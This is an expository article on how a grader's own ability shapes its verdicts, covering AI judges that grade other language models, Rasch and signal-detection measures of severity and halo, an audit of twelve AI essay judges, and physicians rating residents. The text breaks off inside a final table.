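# How a grader's own competence affects its verdicts on others' answers

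## What it means for a grader's ability to affect a verdict

A grader is a person or system that gives an answer a score or verdict. Teachers grade homework, scientists review each other's papers, and AI developers now use language models (programs that produce text) to grade the work of other language models. Many graders are no better at the task than those they grade, and some are worse. Researchers in psychology, education and artificial intelligence have therefore asked how much a verdict depends on the answer and how much on the grader's ability.

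In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models grade one another's answers, and in one case the grader got the problem wrong itself. In the problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball from his bag into hers, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob draws from six balls, two of which share a colour, and the bags match only if he draws one of those two, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered 1/3. GPT-4o, a much larger model, graded that answer. In its explanation, it correctly counted six possible draws and two favourable ones, but it put the probability at 1/5 and rejected the answer. On average, the models solved this problem in 7.5% of their attempts.

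The candidate answer is the answer being graded, here 1/3. An AI judge is a language model that grades answers. The model whose answers it grades is the policy, a reinforcement learning term that *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Chenyu Zhou, 2026) uses for a model being trained on a judge's verdicts. GPT-4o's grading was reference-free, meaning it had no reference answer, a trusted answer to compare the candidate with. If it had been given 1/3 as the reference answer, it could have graded the candidate by comparing the two, without using any probability theory.

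When a grader can only accept or reject answers, four rates describe its verdicts. The true acceptance rate is the share of right answers it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share it rejects. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the true rejection rate is the share it rejects. GPT-4o's verdict was a false rejection. If it rejected the answer because it had failed the problem itself, this is an example of a competence effect, meaning a part of the verdict that depends on the grader's ability rather than the quality of the answer.

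### Three claims about ability

"Ability affects verdicts" can mean that a more capable grader is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, that it is harsher or milder with everything, or that it gives credit to different right answers. People often conflate these claims. The difference matters in practice because adding a few marks to every score can correct excess harshness but won't help if the grader confuses good work with bad.

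Discrimination is the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate. A perfect grader scores 1, and a grader who accepts right and wrong answers equally often scores 0. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, the psychologists Kruger and Dunning (1999) predicted that unskilled people would be poor at telling good work from bad, because producing a right answer and recognising one draw on the same knowledge. They asked 17 students who had scored in the bottom quarter on a grammar test and 19 who had scored in the top quarter to grade five classmates' tests. The grades correlated with the true scores at 0.37 on average for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong students. These correlations don't measure harshness, because taking three marks off every test would not change them. Kruger and Dunning also added up the errors in each student's grades, which came to 17.4 marks for the weak group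 and 9.2 for the strong group. That total mixes poor discrimination with harshness or leniency. Dunning has since written of the "predicament of the flawed evaluator", in which people often miss high competence in others.

Severity is a grader's tendency to score the same work lower than other graders, and leniency is the opposite. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines leniency as the judge's total minus the true total, averaged over responses, which is easy to compute when the true marks are known. When they aren't, statistical rating models estimate leniency by comparing graders. AI judges differ a good deal in leniency. In *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, a large cluster of judges accepted almost everything, including failures. A smaller, stricter cluster caught more of the failures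 but also rejected more of the successes. A lenient judge and a strict one can have the same overall accuracy.

A grader's ability may also affect which right answers get credit. A grader may work out its own answer and use it as the key, as GPT-4o seems to have done. It then accepts right answers only to questions that it got right. In tasks with many good answers, such as proofs or essays, grading this way would favour answers that use a method the grader knows.

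The table shows what each claim predicts when a grader moves from questions it can answer to ones it cannot. The severity entries apply if ignorance makes a grader harsher, and both reverse if it makes the grader more lenient.

| | Candidate is right | Candidate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader can answer the question** | Mostly accepts | Mostly rejects |
| **Grader cannot answer the question** | *Discrimination:* accepts less often. *Severity:* accepts less often. *Own answer as key:* rejects, because the candidate conflicts with its own answer. | *Discrimination:* accepts more often. *Severity:* accepts less often. *Own answer as key:* accepts a repeat of its own mistake and rejects other mistakes. |

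All three claims can explain why a grader rejects a right answer, so it is mainly the right-hand column that distinguishes them. A grader that only loses its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones will fall no lower than chance, while one that marks by a wrong key can do worse. Zhou and colleagues found below-chance grading on hard verbal reasoning problems. This fits the own-key account but doesn't establish it, because unusually convincing wrong answers could have the same effect.

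A grader's method also determines whether its ignorance makes it too strict or too lenient. Chenyu Zhou considers a judge that settles on its own answer before using the candidate answer, and then accepts only an exact match. This judge can accept a wrong answer only if it has made the identical mistake, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions. Its ignorance makes it reject right answers. A judge that looks at the candidate answer and scores how plausible it seems has no such limit, and its ignorance leaves it open to accepting any wrong answer that looks good.

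### A worked example with invented figures

In this invented example, a grader marks 1,000 candidate answers, half of them right. It can answer the questions behind 800 of them, and in that group it accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. In the other 200, it accepts 70% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

| Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Verdicts that agree with the truth |
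|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader can answer | 380 of 400 | 40 of 400 | 0.85 | 740 of 800 (92.5%) |
| Grader cannot answer | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.10 | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| All | 450 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.70 | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |

The grader does barely better than chance on a fifth of the material, but a reader who sees only the bottom row will think it dependable. If it could answer the questions behind 950 of the candidates, overall agreement would rise above 90%, but its verdicts on the rest would be just as poor.

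Discrimination falls from 0.85 in the first row to 0.10 in the second. Severity also falls. The grader accepts 52.5% of all candidates where it knows the answer and 65% where it does not, even though it rejects more right answers where it does not. The table cannot show whether the grader uses its own answer as the key, because that depends on which 60 wrong answers it accepted. If 30 of the 100 wrong candidates repeated the grader's own mistake and it accepted all 30, it would have accepted only 30 of the other 70, or 43%.

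Agreement also depends on how many candidates are right. If 180 of the 200 candidates in the weak group were right and the grader stayed the same, its agreement there would rise from 55% to 67%. A grader that accepted every candidate would reach 90%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem with two real judges that looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. The judge with 90% accuracy missed 36 violations, while the judge with 85% accuracy missed 20.

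Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by discrimination (Youden's J in statistics) or by balanced accuracy, the average of the true acceptance and true rejection rates, which ranks judges identically. They reason that if a share *x* of a policy's answers is right, the judge accepts a share equal to the true acceptance rate times *x* plus the false acceptance rate times (1 − *x*). When *x* changes, the share accepted therefore changes by that amount times the discrimination. In the invented example, two policies whose true accuracy differs by 20 points would look 17 points apart on questions the grader can answer and 2 points apart on the rest. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for this unevenness by allowing a judge's error rates to vary between parts of the test set.

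### Hard questions as a rival explanation

The fall from 0.85 to 0.10 may have a cause other than the grader's ability. Questions that one grader cannot answer tend to be hard for everyone, and hard questions may be harder to grade regardless of the grader's ability, because their solutions are longer and the errors less obvious. Several experiments split questions by whether the grader can answer them, but that split alone cannot distinguish the effect of the grader's ability from the effect of the question's difficulty.

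Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the average share of successful attempts across many models, with 64 attempts per model. As problems got harder, both large and small judges accepted fewer of the right answers (the left-hand column of the two-by-two table). The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend.

A fair test gives the same question and the same candidate to graders of different ability. In the invented example, the 200 troublesome candidates would go to an abler grader who can answer the questions. If it accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, ability probably explains the first grader's trouble. If it accepts 75% and 55%, its discrimination is 0.20, hardly better than the first grader's, and most of the trouble lies in the questions.

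The candidate has to stay the same because some wrong answers are harder to detect than others. Zhou and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5-72B grade two wrong answers to a question about the chance that two random picks from the first six primes have an even sum. It rejected a weaker model's answer, which contradicted itself, and worked out the correct answer, 13/18. It accepted GPT-4o's answer, which overlooked the case where both picks are 2 but was otherwise coherent. Across the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

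Each of the 15 models in that study graded answers from all the others, which comes close to the fair test. Better solvers were better judges overall, but the link depended on difficulty. It was nearly linear for problems of medium difficulty, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, and on hard problems in the other subjects, greater ability brought almost no improvement. The study measured ability as a model's average over the whole test set, so a model with a high average may still have been unable to answer a particular question it was grading.

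Correcting for difficulty statistically is a weaker substitute, partly because people and models find different things hard. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI judges decide whether one sentence follows from another in 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote fell 22 points short of what independent judges would have achieved, and difficulty, as measured by disagreement among the 100 people, explained only 6.8% of that shortfall. Adjusting for how hard people find an item could therefore miss most of what makes it hard for models.

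Abler graders may also differ from weaker ones in caution or training, so a difference in their verdicts on the same answers may not be due to ability. Kruger and Dunning addressed this problem by changing ability directly. After 140 students had done ten logic puzzles, a random half received a short lesson in the technique, and then all the students marked their own ten answers as right or wrong. Among students who had scored in the bottom quarter, those who had the lesson marked an average of 9.3 answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for those who didn't. The untrained students did worse than chance because they marked their own wrong answers as right. This is strong evidence that ability matters, though the lesson taught the method for exactly these puzzles, which is close to giving students an answer key.

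### Checking and solving

For many tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding it, so a grader can judge some answers that it could not have found itself. For example, finding a root of *x*³ − 4*x*² − 7*x* + 10 = 0 takes some algebra or luck, but checking the candidate *x* = 5 takes only arithmetic: 125 − 100 − 35 + 10 = 0. This advantage depends on the exact question. Substitution also confirms *x* = 1, so if the question asks for the largest root, a grader that only substitutes will accept 1 as a correct answer when it is wrong.

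Some answers are simple to check but can be very hard to find. A standard example in computer science is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route only requires following it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can separate right responses from wrong ones on such tasks without becoming able to produce right ones efficiently.

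The bag problem has no such shortcut. A grader can't tell whether 1/3 is right just by looking at it, and must either follow the argument or redo it. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the sum of two 900-digit numbers as a task where checking takes about as much work as solving. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. He also points out that preparation can make checking easier, since an answer key makes it trivial to check the final answer to a competition problem, and good test cases do much the same for code.

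The number of acceptable answers also affects how hard checking is compared with solving. According to the formal comparison in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), anyone who can solve a question with a single right answer can also check an answer to it, by solving the question and comparing. When a question has more right answers, solving it gets easier because any one of them will do. The checker still has to judge every borderline answer correctly, so checking may be harder than solving.

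For factual questions, the difference between answering and grading resembles the one psychologists draw between recall and recognition. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that language models could verify facts better than they could produce them, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training.

Evidence from mathematics is mixed, partly because studies score checking differently. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to very hard problems. The share of steps they judged accurately was consistently higher than the share they had got right. These shares would be equal for a model that approved every step, so the result shows only that the models did better than they would have by approving everything.

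Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, used a much harder test, in which the judge had to name the first wrong step in a worked solution. GPT-4 solved 94.9% of a set of school-level problems but found the first wrong step in only 4.7% of the flawed solutions to them. Some of those failures may be due to how the steps were numbered. In one case from a harder set, GPT-4 described the same mistake that the human annotator had marked but assigned it to the next step, which counted as a miss.

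The same study's counterpart to the bag problem is to find 1/*a* + 1/*b*, given *a* + *b* = 7 and *a*³ + *b*³ = 42. GPT-4 failed to solve it but correctly passed a worked solution that used the sum-of-cubes identity to reach 21/43. Each line of that solution follows from the one before, so a grader can check it without having thought of the identity. It is less certain that GPT-4 did check it, because on that harder set it located the error in only 10% of flawed solutions, and it might have passed this one with a mistake in it. Giving it the same solution with one sign changed would help to show whether it did.

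## Measuring severity and halo in human and AI graders

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, measure an essay grader's severity by comparing it with other graders, because essays have no answer key for counting the right answers a grader rejects. Average marks are not enough for this comparison, since a grader with a low average may be harsh or may have received weak essays. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre set out in 1989, estimates the severity of the graders and the quality of the essays together. A facet is anything that may systematically move a score, such as the essay, the grader or the marking criterion.

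### The many-facet Rasch model

The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in logits. If a grader passes an essay with probability 0.8, the odds of a pass are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. The log-odds are 0 when a pass and a fail are equally likely, and positive when a pass is more likely. They can take any value, so adding and subtracting effects never produces an impossible probability.

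On a scale with several scores, the model compares each score with the one just below it. The psychometrician Thomas Eckes explains the equation in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009):

ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *α* − *β* − *τ*ₖ

The left side is the log-odds of score *k* rather than the next lower score. On the right, *θ* is the quality of the work (or the proficiency of the person who did it), *α* is the grader's severity, *β* is the difficulty of the criterion, and *τ*ₖ is the difficulty of the step up to score *k*.

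Suppose a grader marks an essay of quality 1 as either pass or fail, and the criterion difficulty and the threshold are both 0. The log-odds of a pass are 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 under a mild grader with severity −0.5, or a probability of 0.82. Under a harsh grader with severity +1, they are 1 − 1 = 0, or a probability of 0.50. Severity matters most for borderline work. An essay of quality 4 would pass with probability 0.99 under the mild grader and 0.95 under the harsh one.

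The other two terms, difficulty and threshold, are needed when there are several criteria and scores. In *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, Eckes used essays from a German language exam, which graders placed in one of four levels on three criteria. In *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, Eckes and Jin (2022) later estimated a difficulty of −0.77 for the criterion "global impression" and a threshold of 3.02 for its step up to the top level. For an essay of quality 1 and a grader of severity 0, the log-odds of the top level over the one below it are therefore 1 + 0.77 − 3.02 = −1.25. A grader choosing between those two levels has a 22% chance of giving the top one. For "linguistic realization", a harder criterion, the same calculation gives 8%.

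When two graders mark the same essay on the same criterion, only the severity term on the right side of the equation differs, so the difference in their log-odds is the difference in their severity. The graders don't all have to mark the same essays, but the essays they share must connect them, directly or through other graders. In the German data, 18 trained graders marked 307 essays, with two graders per essay, and one of the 18 marked two essays from each of the others' piles to link the whole group.

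The graders' severities ran from −2.24 to 2.40, a spread of 4.64 logits, which was almost a third of the spread between the examinees. One pair of graders shared 21 essays and gave the same level to only five. On the other 16, the same grader always gave the higher level. Their marks still correlated at 0.66 because they broadly agreed on which essays were better. Adjusted for the essays each had marked, their averages were 3.08 and 4.17 on a scale from 2 to 5.

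*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the basic model assumes all graders are equally consistent, a limitation that matters a great deal for questions about competence. Under this assumption, one extra logit of quality raises every grader's log-odds by one logit. A grader who can hardly tell good work from bad breaks the assumption, but the model has no term for this, so the problem appears only in the residuals, the differences between the grader's scores and the model's expected scores. Psychometricians standardise the residuals, square them and average them for each grader. The result should be about 1, and a higher figure means the grader's marks are more erratic than expected. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, caution that these fit statistics also respond to halo and to a narrow use of the scale,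 so a bad figure does not identify its cause.

Researchers disagree about what to do when a Rasch model fits the grades poorly. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), the Rasch tradition treats poor fit as information about the graders, the items or the concept being measured, not as a reason to change the model. Other researchers do change the model, by adding a slope for each grader. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) does this for AI judges that choose between two answers. Its model multiplies the strength of the case for one answer by the judge's slope, then adds the judge's bias towards that answer. A judge with a slope near zero therefore hardly responds to the answers' merits.

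However, the "merits" in that model reflect a preference that the judges share, and the estimates don't take into account which answers are correct. The same is true of quality in any Rasch analysis without outside marks. If most graders accept a plausible but faulty proof, the model will rate it highly, and the one grader who saw the fault will look severe or erratic. Kohli's nine AI judges shared errors, which shows that this can happen in practice.

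### Halo

Graders often give separate marks for content, organisation and language. Halo is the spread of one overall impression into all of them. Eckes and Jin's 2022 paper lists three ways it can arise: a general impression may affect every mark, one striking feature such as neat handwriting may dominate, or the grader may not properly distinguish the criteria. Unfamiliarity with the marking guidelines could cause this last problem, but so could tiredness.

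Even a perfect grader's marks on different criteria would correlate, because people who organise an essay well also tend to write good sentences. Psychometricians call this true halo. Illusory halo is the extra correlation that comes from the grader's error.

Researchers separate illusory halo from real relationships between criteria by looking at residuals, the grader's scores minus the scores the model expects. If the model expects an essay to get 3.2 for content and 2.8 for language, and the grader gives 4 for both, the residuals are +0.8 and +1.2. If the two residuals rise and fall together over many essays, that suggests illusory halo, because the expected scores already allow for good essays being good on both criteria. But the model has only one number for each essay's quality, so if content and organisation are more closely related to each other than to language, their residuals will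 correlate even for a perfect grader.

Jin and Chiu's 2022 model sorts graders into normal graders and halo graders, who treat all criteria as equally difficult. If language is harder than content, a normal grader will tend to give lower marks for language, while a halo grader will give similar marks for both. The model is weak at telling them apart when the criteria are about equally hard, because normal graders then also give similar marks across criteria.

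Eckes and Jin applied this model to the 18 German graders and to another 12 who had marked essays on nine criteria. They found one possible halo grader among the 18, though the estimate was too uncertain to rely on, and three clearer cases among the 12. The halo model did not fit either set of marks better than the ordinary model, and switching to it moved examinees by only about one place in the ranking. These were trained graders who marked a few dozen essays each, so halo may be stronger elsewhere.

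### Adding the grader's ability to the model

Severity and halo alone do not show that a grader's competence affected its verdicts. A grader may be severe because it notices flaws that others miss or because it overlooks merits. A grader who cannot follow a proof may judge every part of it by its neatness, but so may an expert in a hurry. The Rasch model does not measure whether a grader could do the task, and Eckes noted in 2009 that there was little research into the causes of severity.

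Testing for a competence effect also requires knowing, for each verdict, whether the candidate answer is right and whether the grader can answer the question alone. Both facts can enter the pass/fail model as extra terms. The version below illustrates this with the invented grader from the previous section, and is not an established model.

log-odds of acceptance = *gC* − *α* + *sU* − *kCU*

Here *C* is +½ for a right candidate answer and −½ for a wrong one, while *U* is 1 if the grader cannot answer the question and 0 if it can. On questions the grader can answer, *α* is its severity and the gap *g* is how much higher the log-odds of acceptance are for right answers than for wrong ones. On questions it cannot answer, its leniency changes by *s* and the gap shrinks by *k*.

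The invented grader accepts 95% of right candidates and 10% of wrong ones on questions it can answer. In log-odds these rates are 2.94 and −2.20, which gives a gap of 5.14 and a midpoint of 0.37. On questions it cannot answer, it accepts 70% and 60%, or 0.85 and 0.41 in log-odds, which gives a gap of 0.44 and a midpoint of 0.63. The leniency term *s* is the rise in the midpoint, about 0.25, and the loss of discrimination *k* is the fall in the gap, 4.70. Nearly all of the change is therefore lost discrimination, even though the grader's higher overall acceptance rate on questions it cannot answer looked like a marked increase in leniency.

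The table compares this grader with two imaginary ones that start from the same place and change in only one respect.

| | Change in leniency | Gap between right and wrong | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader can answer | none | 5.14 | 95% | 10% |
| Cannot answer, only more lenient | +2 | 5.14 | 99% | 45% |
| Cannot answer, only less discriminating | none | 1.00 | 71% | 47% |
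| Cannot answer, invented example | +0.25 | 0.44 | 70% | 60% |

The purely lenient grader and the purely undiscriminating one accept almost the same share of wrong answers, 45% and 47%, so a researcher who tested them only on wrong answers could not tell them apart. Testing them on right answers too would separate them easily. The table also shows a weakness in measuring discrimination by subtracting the acceptance rate for wrong answers from the rate for right answers. For the purely lenient grader, this difference falls from 0.85 to 0.54, even though the gap in log-odds has not changed.

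Psychologists make the same separation in signal detection theory and call the two parts sensitivity and bias. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, used 168,000 trials to test whether temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a language model's output, would change only the bias of three models. Temperature changed their sensitivity as well. Something that seems to affect only a model's bias may therefore also affect its sensitivity, which is a good reason to estimate both at once.

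The illustration leaves out question difficulty, which would need its own term and an interaction with *C*. Estimating all these terms requires questions that some graders can answer and others cannot. Adding a term for whether a wrong candidate answer repeats the grader's own mistake would test whether the grader uses its own answer as the key.

### An audit of twelve AI judges

The most thorough measurement of severity and halo in AI judges is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026). Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Twelve language models from four providers scored 2,377 student essays, three times each. Of these, 977 were practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, and were scored on five criteria for a total of 1,000 points. The other 1,400 were English essays that two trained people had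 already marked. Only 11 models scored the English essays because one provider withdrew a model partway through.

On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, scored 30 points above the human marks on average. The most severe, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. Each essay had one set of human marks, which came from online correction services with no information about who gave them. This makes the marks an unreliable standard for calling any judge too harsh, but the 219-point spread between judges doesn't depend on them.

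All 12 judges' scores had correlations of .47 to .56 with the human marks. Correlations don't measure harshness, which is where the judges differed most, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would miss that difference. On the English essays, the two trained people's average scores differed by about 1% of the score range, while the AI judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. A group of eleven judges is more likely to include an extreme one than a group of two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The AI judges' standard deviations were 8 to 15 times as large, although two people give only a rough idea of how much trained graders vary.

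In the same data, severity is a poor guide to skill. Claude Opus 4.6 and Amazon's Nova Lite were almost equally harsh, at 147 and 148 points below the human marks, yet Opus had the highest correlation with those marks and Nova Lite the lowest. Severity also depended on whether the instructions asked for one overall score or five separate ones, which presumably does not affect how well a model understands essays. When giving one overall score, some judges became harsher and others milder, by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks.

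*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found something similar on questions with known answers. Its 60 combinations of model, prompt and scale were all between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate, but more detailed prompts made the judges stricter. Switching models changed accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average and leniency by 23.2 points.

A single severity figure can also hide a grader's weak ability to tell good answers from bad ones. Sunkavalli's judges scored the fifth of the Brazilian essays with the lowest human marks 62 points above those marks, and the fifth with the highest 216 points below. The judges may have compressed the range of scores, but errors in the human marks would produce the same pattern, because the essays with the lowest marks include some that people had marked too low. For the English essays, Sunkavalli avoided this problem by grouping the essays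 by one person's marks and comparing the judges' scores with the other person's. In two of the four sets of essays, the compression remained, and the judges responded less to quality than the people did. It was absent in the third set and reversed in the fourth.

New versions of a model often graded differently from the old ones. Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. In all five comparisons between versions, scores shifted by at least 19 points, more than chance would explain. Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would change while agreement with the human marks stayed the same. The prediction failed, because agreement also changed in four of the five comparisons. However, a shift in severity can itself lower the measure of agreement used, and the plain correlations for Sonnet and Nova moved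 by only .02 and .03. The judges ran on a commercial service, so changes in its software may have contributed.

#### The halo result that reversed

Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different criteria. It was .26 for the AI judges on the Brazilian essays and averaged .15 for trained people on two sets of English essays, which suggested that the AI judges had more halo. But the AI judges and the people graded different essays, in different languages and on different criteria, and the human figures ranged from zero in one set to .26 in the other.

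Sunkavalli then had the AI judges mark the English essays on the same criteria as the people, and fitted a single model to all the graders in each set. The AI judges had earlier appeared to exceed the people on this measure, but now they fell below them in both sets. Their median was .19 in one set, against .36 and .47 for the two people, and .37 in the other, against .53 and .59.

The human halo figures rose from .00–.26 to .36–.59 when AI judges were added to the model, although the human marks were the same in both analyses. Residuals depend on the scores the model predicts, which depend on the other graders included, so a halo figure from one study can't be compared with a figure from another. Sunkavalli ran the second analysis only after seeing the first and treats the question as open. There is better evidence that halo can be reduced. When six of the AI judges scored each criterion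 in a separate request, their median halo fell from .31 to .16.

#### Calibrating on human-scored essays

Severity is partly constant, so a user can estimate it from a small set of human-marked essays and subtract it. The judges' typical error on the Brazilian essays was 191 points without this calibration, 167 after calibrating on 10 essays, and 160 after calibrating on 100. Stretching or shrinking the scale as well reduced the error to 154 points.

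Most of the error therefore remained. Part of it comes from noise in the human marks, but the judges also disagreed about particular essays. These disagreements accounted for 14.3% of the variance in scores, and differences in overall severity accounted for another 16.7%. Weak discrimination and differences in taste would both contribute to the disagreements over particular essays. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge makes the result steadier but doesn't remove disagreements between judges.

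The remaining errors matter when there is a pass mark. With the pass mark at 600 points, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judging by the human marks. After calibration on 100 essays, wrongful fails fell to 10% but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

### What "ability" means in item-response studies

The Rasch model is part of item response theory, a larger family of models that several researchers applied to AI graders in 2026. Some of them estimated a grader's "ability", which is not the same as its solve accuracy, the share of questions it gets right when it works alone.

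In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) gave 17 fairly small models reference answers and had them label students' short science answers as correct, contradictory, partially correct, irrelevant or off the subject. The analysis treated the log-odds that a model matched the experts' label as the model's grading ability minus the difficulty of the student's answer, plus an adjustment for how well that model graded answers to that question.

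Models with similar overall scores differed in their accuracy on hard answers. On the hardest fifth of answers in one dataset, Gemma-3-12B chose the right label 16.6% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 2.1%. Some decline was inevitable, because an answer counted as hard when these same models mislabelled it, but that does not explain why some models declined more than others. As answers got harder, the models chose "partially correct" more often. Human graders can similarly tend to stay near the middle of the scale, which Eckes and Jin model separately from severity.

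A competence effect might show up in the adjustments for particular questions, since a model that doesn't know how a circuit works would probably misjudge many answers about it. Testing this would require comparing the adjustments with the models' own attempts at the questions. The reference answers would probably weaken any link between the two.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and AI judges have trouble with the same cases. They fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to the ratings of 17 AI judges. They counted a case as hard to judge if its ratings were far from the Rasch model's predictions. When they used only the three expert raters and the larger AI judges, the rank correlation between the two groups was .69 for estimates of quality and .09 for estimates of which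 cases were hard.

The AI judges had particular trouble judging whether a summary agrees with its source (consistency). With all the raters included, 75% of the consistency ratings counted as hard for the AI judges, compared with 51% for the people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. These mismatches add to Kohli's evidence that how hard a rating is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI judges.

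### Reliability statistics that describe the answers

High agreement between graders does not prove that they are competent. Niu, Bradley and colleagues point out in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* that graders can agree closely while sharing the same bias, which Eckes calls the agreement–accuracy paradox. Two equally harsh graders will agree with each other, as will two who misunderstand a question in the same way.

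Statistics for a single judge can mislead in another way. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI judges with slightly altered prompts, such as ones with added typos. They calculated each judge's marginal reliability, which is the variance in the estimated quality of the answers divided by the sum of that variance and the uncertainty of the estimates. They treat a value above 0.7 as acceptable and a low value as a sign that the model lacks a basic ability to judge.

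*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* disputes that reading. If the answers are similar in quality, the variance between them is small and the reliability will be low however good the judge is. Some of Choi and colleagues' results fit this objection. GPT-4o had a reliability of 0.92 when it rated the relevance of summaries and 0.48 when it rated whether chat replies were understandable. All seven judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 on understandability, which suggests that the low values came more from the replies or the yes/no scale than from any one judge's ability.

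An experiment in the same paper found a similar problem with a different statistic. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points, and the researcher knew which points each answer contained. KR-20, a common measure of how consistently the items on a test rank the answers, was 0.5223 for Haiku's 180 usable sets of verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free verdicts. As a measure of reliability, it would therefore have barely distinguished Haiku from a perfect judge. In simulations with Haiku's error rate of 4.7%, changing only the spread of quality among the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

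A judge's errors don't necessarily lower KR-20. Random errors at Haiku's rates would have lowered it to about 0.47, but Haiku's errors clustered within particular answers, which made its verdicts look more consistent. Ignorance of a topic could plausibly cause such clusters, so a judge's lack of knowledge might raise its apparent reliability.

Comparing the verdicts with the truth showed that nearly all of Haiku's errors were lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. We can't tell from these rates whether Haiku was more lenient on science it did not know. Testing that would require having Haiku answer the 15 questions itself, then calculating both error rates separately for the questions it got wrong.

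## Whether more skilled people grade more harshly or more accurately

In Sunkavalli's audit, an AI judge's severity was a poor predictor of its skill. Among people, severity and skill seem to be linked, at least in medicine. The most direct evidence comes from Kogan, Conforti and colleagues (2010), who tested physicians' clinical skills and then had them rate trainees, expecting the more skilled physicians to be stricter.

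### Physicians rating trainees

Forty-four physicians who taught internal medicine completed the study. Each saw eight standardised patients, people trained to present the same case to every doctor. The patients scored the physicians on history-taking (asking about symptoms and background), physical examination, counselling and patient satisfaction. The physicians then watched four videos of residents (doctors in specialist training) and rated each one on seven competencies from 1 to 9, where 1–3 was unsatisfactory, 4–6 satisfactory and 7–9 superior.

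Physicians who took better histories gave others lower ratings for interviewing. The correlation was −0.49 in the conference abstract, which covered 43 physicians and controlled for their experience of supervising residents. It was −0.55 in the later journal article, according to a blog summary, *Article review* (2011). Better history-takers also gave lower ratings for organisation (−0.35). In the article, physicians who scored higher on their manner with patients, such as asking open-ended questions and not interrupting, also gave lower ratings for interviewing (−0.41), physical examination (−0.42) and organisation (−0.36).

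A correlation of −0.55 means that differences in history-taking skill account for about 30% of the variance in interviewing ratings. With only 44 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.30 to −0.73. The weaker correlations are less certain, because the abstract's four skill scores and seven competencies allow 28 correlations, and one or two of those would pass the usual significance test by chance. The correlation between history-taking skill and interviewing ratings would still be significant after correcting for 28 tests, but a correlation of −0.35 would not.

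The pattern also only partly fits a competence effect. With such an effect, physicians who are good at physical examination should rate it more strictly, but the correlations reported for that competency involve patient satisfaction and manner instead. Perhaps conscientious physicians are both better with patients and harder to please.

Stricter ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, either. The invented ratings below show two ways a skilled physician could be stricter than a less skilled one.

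| | Resident who deserves 2 | Resident who deserves 5 | Resident who deserves 8 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled physician | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Skilled physician who discriminates better | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Skilled physician who is only stricter | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

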